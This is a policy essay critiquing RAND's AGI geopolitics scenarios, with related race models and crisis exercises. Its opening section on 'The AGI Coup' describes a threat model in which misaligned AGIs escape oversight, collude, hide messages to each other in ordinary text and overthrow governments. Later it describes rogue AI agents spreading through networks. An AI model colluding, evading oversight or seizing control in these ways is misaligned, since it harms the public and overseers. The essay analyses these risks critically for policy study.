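The next assumption is that human oversight and technical safeguards fail. People often defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, especially if they must decide quickly or can't easily check the answer. Some developers also plan to use AI to design and supervise more advanced AI, and errors could compound from one generation to the next. Pavel and colleagues note that many safety measures for nuclear reactors, aircraft and cars came only after costly accidents. But people survived those accidents and learned from them, so a coup could succeed only if the earlier failures were too small to prompt reform or the first large one was impossible to reverse.

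The AGIs must also be able and willing to collude. The authors cite AI agents that learned to cooperate in multiplayer games, and early research on language models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text. They concede that the scenario requires collusion on a greater scale than researchers have shown. The game-playing agents had a shared objective, whereas AGIs from competing companies might have conflicting goals and reasons to expose each other. The authors also mention a route that requires less collusion, in which people voluntarily hand over more and more decisions for efficiency, but they call it highly speculative.

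The report offers no direct evidence for the final assumption, that misaligned AGIs acting together could overthrow governments. It compares a takeover by military AI to an ordinary military coup, then says that human examples are of limited use and that it won't try to identify how a takeover would happen. This leaves a large gap, since an AGI that seeks power might still lack the means to take it.

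The present risk appears to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of that report.

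The limits of current models offer little long-term protection against a scenario that starts with rapid gains in capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research and development.

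It is hard to see why The AGI Coup counts as centralized. Pavel and colleagues label the decentralized half of their grid "multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI," which is almost exactly how this scenario begins. A single dominant actor appears only at the end, when the AGIs form a coalition. The race also drives much of the story, because competition makes the companies hasty.

A government that took the grid literally might try to prevent a coup by encouraging more developers, which could make the race worse. But merging the projects would also be dangerous, because thousands of copies of one misaligned model would probably cooperate more easily than AGIs from rival companies would.

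### Mushroom Cloud Computing

The last scenario takes place before anyone has AGI. The United States is pulling ahead, and its chip controls are denying China the economic and social benefits of AI. Chinese leaders fear economic strangulation, loss of control at home and permanent inferiority. They respond by stepping up efforts to control Taiwan, perhaps threatening an invasion, and the crisis could grow into a larger war.

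China's beliefs about AGI matter more here than AGI's actual capabilities. A false belief that the United States was about to gain an unbeatable advantage could be enough to start a conflict.

Pavel and colleagues rely most on the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Japan, facing American sanctions, decided in 1941 that war was better than decline. The parallel is reasonable, since Japan wanted Southeast Asia's oil and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the oil embargo threatened to immobilize the Japanese navy within a couple of years, whereas a chip embargo slows China's growth in computing power without shutting down the computers it already has. Seizing Taiwan might not help China, because fighting could wreck the chip factories or cut them off from foreign equipment and materials.

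The authors concede that China also differs in having nuclear weapons and an economy deeply integrated with the rest of the world. They suggest that both might restrain it, unless its leaders thought AGI would be decisive. Nuclear weapons should also make falling behind less frightening, because they deter attack even by a more advanced country. To abandon restraint, China's leaders would probably have to believe that AGI could defeat their deterrent or threaten their rule at home.

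The 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program are less convincing precedents. In Iraq, a superpower attacked a much weaker country that turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. This supports the point about mistaken beliefs, but it is weak evidence of whether a weaker power would attack a stronger one. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, which suggests that China might try sabotage before risking an invasion.

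Pavel and colleagues also leave out cases in which states refrained from preventive attacks. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, although it stood to lose its nuclear monopoly. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and decided against it. These cases don't rule out a war over AGI, but they make preventive war seem a less natural response than the report's examples suggest.

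The scenario also assumes that controlling key parts of the supply chain can hold back a rival. In late 2026, American controls on advanced chips were being evaded. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators on December 3 that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Lawmakers also worried that Chinese companies could buy restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or use chips in other countries remotely.

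Nobody has publicly established the scale of the smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats how the chips reached China, and how many did, as unanswered questions. The Senate Banking Committee was still investigating. It authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

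Smuggling shortens the American lead that The New '90s requires, but it also eases the pressure that drives China toward war in this scenario. Stricter enforcement would extend the lead and increase the pressure. If controls cannot hold China back at all, Pavel and colleagues expect AGI to spread among many actors, which would probably avoid this war but create other dangers.

Pavel and colleagues never explain how the conflict halts AGI. The grid labels the scenario "War," and its title suggests nuclear war, but the vignette ends with a growing risk of conflict. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would make new chips scarce, though existing data centers elsewhere could keep running. Governments might put more money into AGI during a war, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Attacks on data centers or a nuclear exchange could stop development, at least for a time, but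 the paper describes neither.

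## What the report tells policymakers, and how RAND's other AGI work bears on it

Pavel and colleagues write that they offer no specific policy recommendations. Their conclusion nevertheless names six factors that they expect to shape the geopolitics of AGI:

- how centralized development is, which they call "perhaps the most crucial factor"
- whether the United States and China cooperate, compete or fight
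- how closely governments work with the companies that build AGI
- whether international institutions can govern AGI, which requires trust between major powers and some way to monitor compliance
- whether developers can make AGI systems reliably pursue the goals they intend
- how well societies cope with automation, manipulated information and lost jobs

Pavel and colleagues then draw three implications. The United States should invest in keeping its lead in AI research, development and talent, build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and develop robust protocols for safety and alignment. These are effectively recommendations, but they are too broad to settle many arguments. For example, Pavel and colleagues list export controls, research funding and international frameworks as ways to influence how centralized development becomes, but they don't say whether governments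 should want more centralization or less.

The report expresses the most confidence in research leadership, which it calls "foundational," and the least in safety protocols, which "may be necessary." The scenarios suggest the reverse order. Research leadership helps in the two futures that favor the United States, but a growing American lead also pushes China toward war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing." Alliances are essential in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" but matter much less in "The New '90s," where the United States is largely self-reliant. Safety work would help in nearly every future in which someone builds AGI. The main exception is "Authoritarian Advantage," because the Chinese government in that scenario needs an AGI that obeys it.

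### Who controls AGI

| Future | Who builds AGI | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and labs in several countries | Mostly the developers, while governments restrict chips and other inputs |
| Cold War 2 | The two superpowers and their large firms | The same governments and firms |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and private groups | Nobody effectively |
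| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, partly outside the treaty | The two governments |
| The New '90s | American companies | The US government |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Unspecified, though China leads in using it | The Chinese state, within China |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AGIs themselves |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

Pavel and colleagues write that experts consistently told them neither states nor corporations alone can govern AGI effectively. They are more tentative in the appendix, where they report that several interviewees proposed a partnership between governments and developers, but that the experts were divided on whether a broad one was possible. Some thought a smaller partnership of the United States and its allies would work better.

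The eight futures are a poor test of the claim. The AGI Coup comes closest to corporate control and ends badly, but Pavel and colleagues also assume a hasty race and AGIs that collude. In Authoritarian Advantage, a state manages AGI well enough for its own purposes, which counts slightly against the claim. The New '90s is their example of a close public-private partnership, but the government takes direct control of development, so its success could equally support state control.

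### Whether centralization decides the outcome

Every outcome appears in both columns of the grid, so the grid can't support the claim by Pavel and colleagues that centralization "consistently emerged" as a determinant across the scenarios. Testing that claim would require two scenarios that differ only in the number of developers, and the report has no such pair. For example, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and "The New '90s" both end with American gains, but besides the number of developers, they differ in whether AGI favors attackers and how much the United States needs its allies.

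Experts interviewed regularly called centralization critical, though not the only thing that matters. Many reasoned that a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than a large number, which would be hard to keep away from untrustworthy people. This is a good argument about safety and proliferation, but a much weaker one about whether the United States or China would come out ahead.

Centralization also matters less if, as CNAS argues, possessing AGI does not automatically bring dominance. CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

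- higher economic growth and productive capacity
- greater influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Some of these could weaken the country that has AGI. A government could lose control of its own systems, or automation could cause unrest at home. A country with a monopoly might therefore gain little, while one that shares the technology with its rivals might gain a lot by using it better than they do. The United States gains this way in the scenario Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, and China does in the scenario Authoritarian Advantage.

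CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. These phases put the futures in order, which Pavel and colleagues don't do. The New '90s might last only a couple of years before turning into Cold War 2, and the war scare in Mushroom Cloud Computing belongs to the second phase, before either of these futures. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

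Unlike Pavel and colleagues, CNAS makes detailed recommendations. It wants the US government to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which would supply some of the signposts missing from the RAND scenarios. It also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which is useful only if a country in second place can still catch up.

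RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how one economy's lead in AI over a rival could grow or shrink, based on the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In some simulations, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others, a modest lead keeps growing because wide deployment generates data that improves the models, or because profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma finds that a lead can grow this way even without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The follower has a much better chance of changing the result if it acts while the gap is small.

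The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it, so it is more useful for understanding how a lead might last than for predicting whether one will. Its results suggest that the initial number of developers may matter less than whether early leads grow. One economy could come to dominate even if several countries develop AGI, and a country that starts with a monopoly could lose it within a few years.

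### RAND's program on AGI

RAND's main program on AGI was the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. RAND launched it in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges, according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. The Initiative was part of the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to the funding note in Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025). The center also produced the scenario report, in which Pavel and colleagues name the center but not the Initiative.

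By October 2025, RAND's AGI reports listed a new Center for the Geopolitics of AGI as their producer. RAND says the center works on strategy, planning and crisis games.

Much of this work builds on a list of five hard national security problems that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published in February 2025. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The first is that AGI might suddenly provide a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defenses. It might also shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor. Finally, the race to build it might cause a war.

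Each of the five appears in at least one of the eight scenarios. For example, AGI giving nonexperts dangerous help fits The Wild Frontier, and AGI acting independently fits The AGI Coup. But Mitre went further than Pavel and colleagues by asking the government to plan for particular contingencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead.

### A model of the race

In December 2025, RAND published a mathematical model of the race between two countries such as the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each country a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The countries choose at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The result depends on four quantities:

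- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still benefit by adopting AGI later.
- *x* is the probability that a country at the baseline pace finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either one accelerates. It covers dangers such as misaligned AGI, new weapons and great-power conflict.

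Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − *x*. Finishing first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the benefit of accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this exceeds *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would have been better off if neither had.

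Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3. The benefit of accelerating is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 7 each | 7 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7.2 for that country, 4.8 for the other | 6.2 for that country, 3.8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

When *c* = 1, accelerating gives a country 7.2 instead of 7 if its rival is cautious, and 6 instead of 4.8 if its rival accelerates. Accelerating is therefore the dominant strategy, and both countries end up with 6.

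When *c* = 2, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 6.2, less than the 7 it would get by also holding back, so mutual restraint is now stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 5 by joining in and only 3.8 by holding back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance (1.2 divided by 2) that its rival will too.

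This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly. It also makes the cheating in The Corked Bottle look less inevitable, since with a high enough *c* the two governments there would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The model also complicates the advice to maintain American leadership. If *B* rose from 4 to 6, the benefit of accelerating would fall to 0.8, and restraint would become stable even with *c* = 1. A credible promise to share the gains from AGI could raise *B* in this way. Policies that leave the loser worse off, such as tighter chip controls, would increase the incentive to race unless they also slowed the rival enough to change its odds of winning.

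Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining a race adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 1.2 to the cost in this example, holding back would be the better response even to a rival that accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the strategies. The second is that both governments agree about the risks. If China thought *c* was 1 and the United States thought it was 2, China would accelerate, and the United States would too if it knew China's estimate.

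In a longer version of the model, AGI might take many rounds to arrive, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries collect these returns for nine rounds on average. With *c* = 2, a country gives up 0.8 by accelerating against a cautious rival. Earning just 0.1 more per round by accelerating would more than make up for this, since it would add 0.9 on average. More time before AGI therefore helps cooperation only if careful development also earns good returns from ordinary AI.

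*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result with another set of RAND models. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is for the United States and China to sabotage each other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation. Wonder weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes add to the instability, much as they do in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Root finds that cooperation on nonproliferation could become possible once the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment. In both sets of models, cooperation therefore depends heavily on a shared belief that AGI is dangerous.

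### Two crisis exercises

Governments would have to make these decisions without knowing what they stood to gain or lose. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises explore how they might do it. In each two-hour exercise, players advise the US president on an AI crisis that gets worse or changes direction halfway through. Gregory Smith, who wrote the scenario report with six others, also co-wrote the reports on two of these exercises, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency.

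*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

Players had to judge whether either technical claim was believable. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to recommend aggressive measures, even ones that bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. To speed up American companies, players often suggested capital investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive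 government data.

This exercise bears most directly on the scenarios Cold War 2, The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing. It supports the idea in Mushroom Cloud Computing that beliefs about AGI could drive a conflict. It also shows how a company that wants public money could influence those beliefs, since it has a reason to announce AGI early.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The exercise starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems worldwide.

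The players' biggest problem was working out who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter or preempt further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

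The exercise most resembles The AGI Coup, but the AGIs in that scenario first make themselves indispensable, while the AI agents in the exercise spread by force and reveal no motives. In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty, and the exercise suggests how one could lead to war instead. Players in every run wanted a back channel to China for this kind of emergency. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose if officials could still trust their communications.

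Players also needed companies to help shut down vulnerable machines, and many noted that AI expertise is concentrated in the private sector. These findings, along with the demand in Two Moonshots for a framework between government and AI companies, are better evidence for partnership than the eight scenarios. But they mostly concern emergencies and do not establish who should control AGI in normal times.

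Nobody in these exercises plays the Chinese government, so the exercises can't show how Beijing would respond. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former US officials. The results are useful for seeing what such people would want in a crisis, but the exercises didn't test whether those things would work.

RAND has since published results on other dangers from the scenarios. In the *Infinite Potential* series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident, a danger that fits The Wild Frontier. In another report in the series, Sytsma and three co-authors, including Smith (2026), examine 26 games about economic and social disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. This supports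 including social disruption among the six factors and is most relevant to the American unrest in Authoritarian Advantage.

### The Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that governments will race to AGI because they expect the first country to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

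In assumption-based planning, the strategy is a hedge. It best fits the Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing scenarios. If a rival's AGI could not disable American defenses, the United States would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to race. For China to have less reason to race, it would need similar confidence in its own defenses. American resilience alone might even alarm Beijing if it looked like preparation for an attack.

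Stronger infrastructure would also help in The Wild Frontier and in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. It would help less in The AGI Coup, where society already trusts and depends on the dangerous systems.
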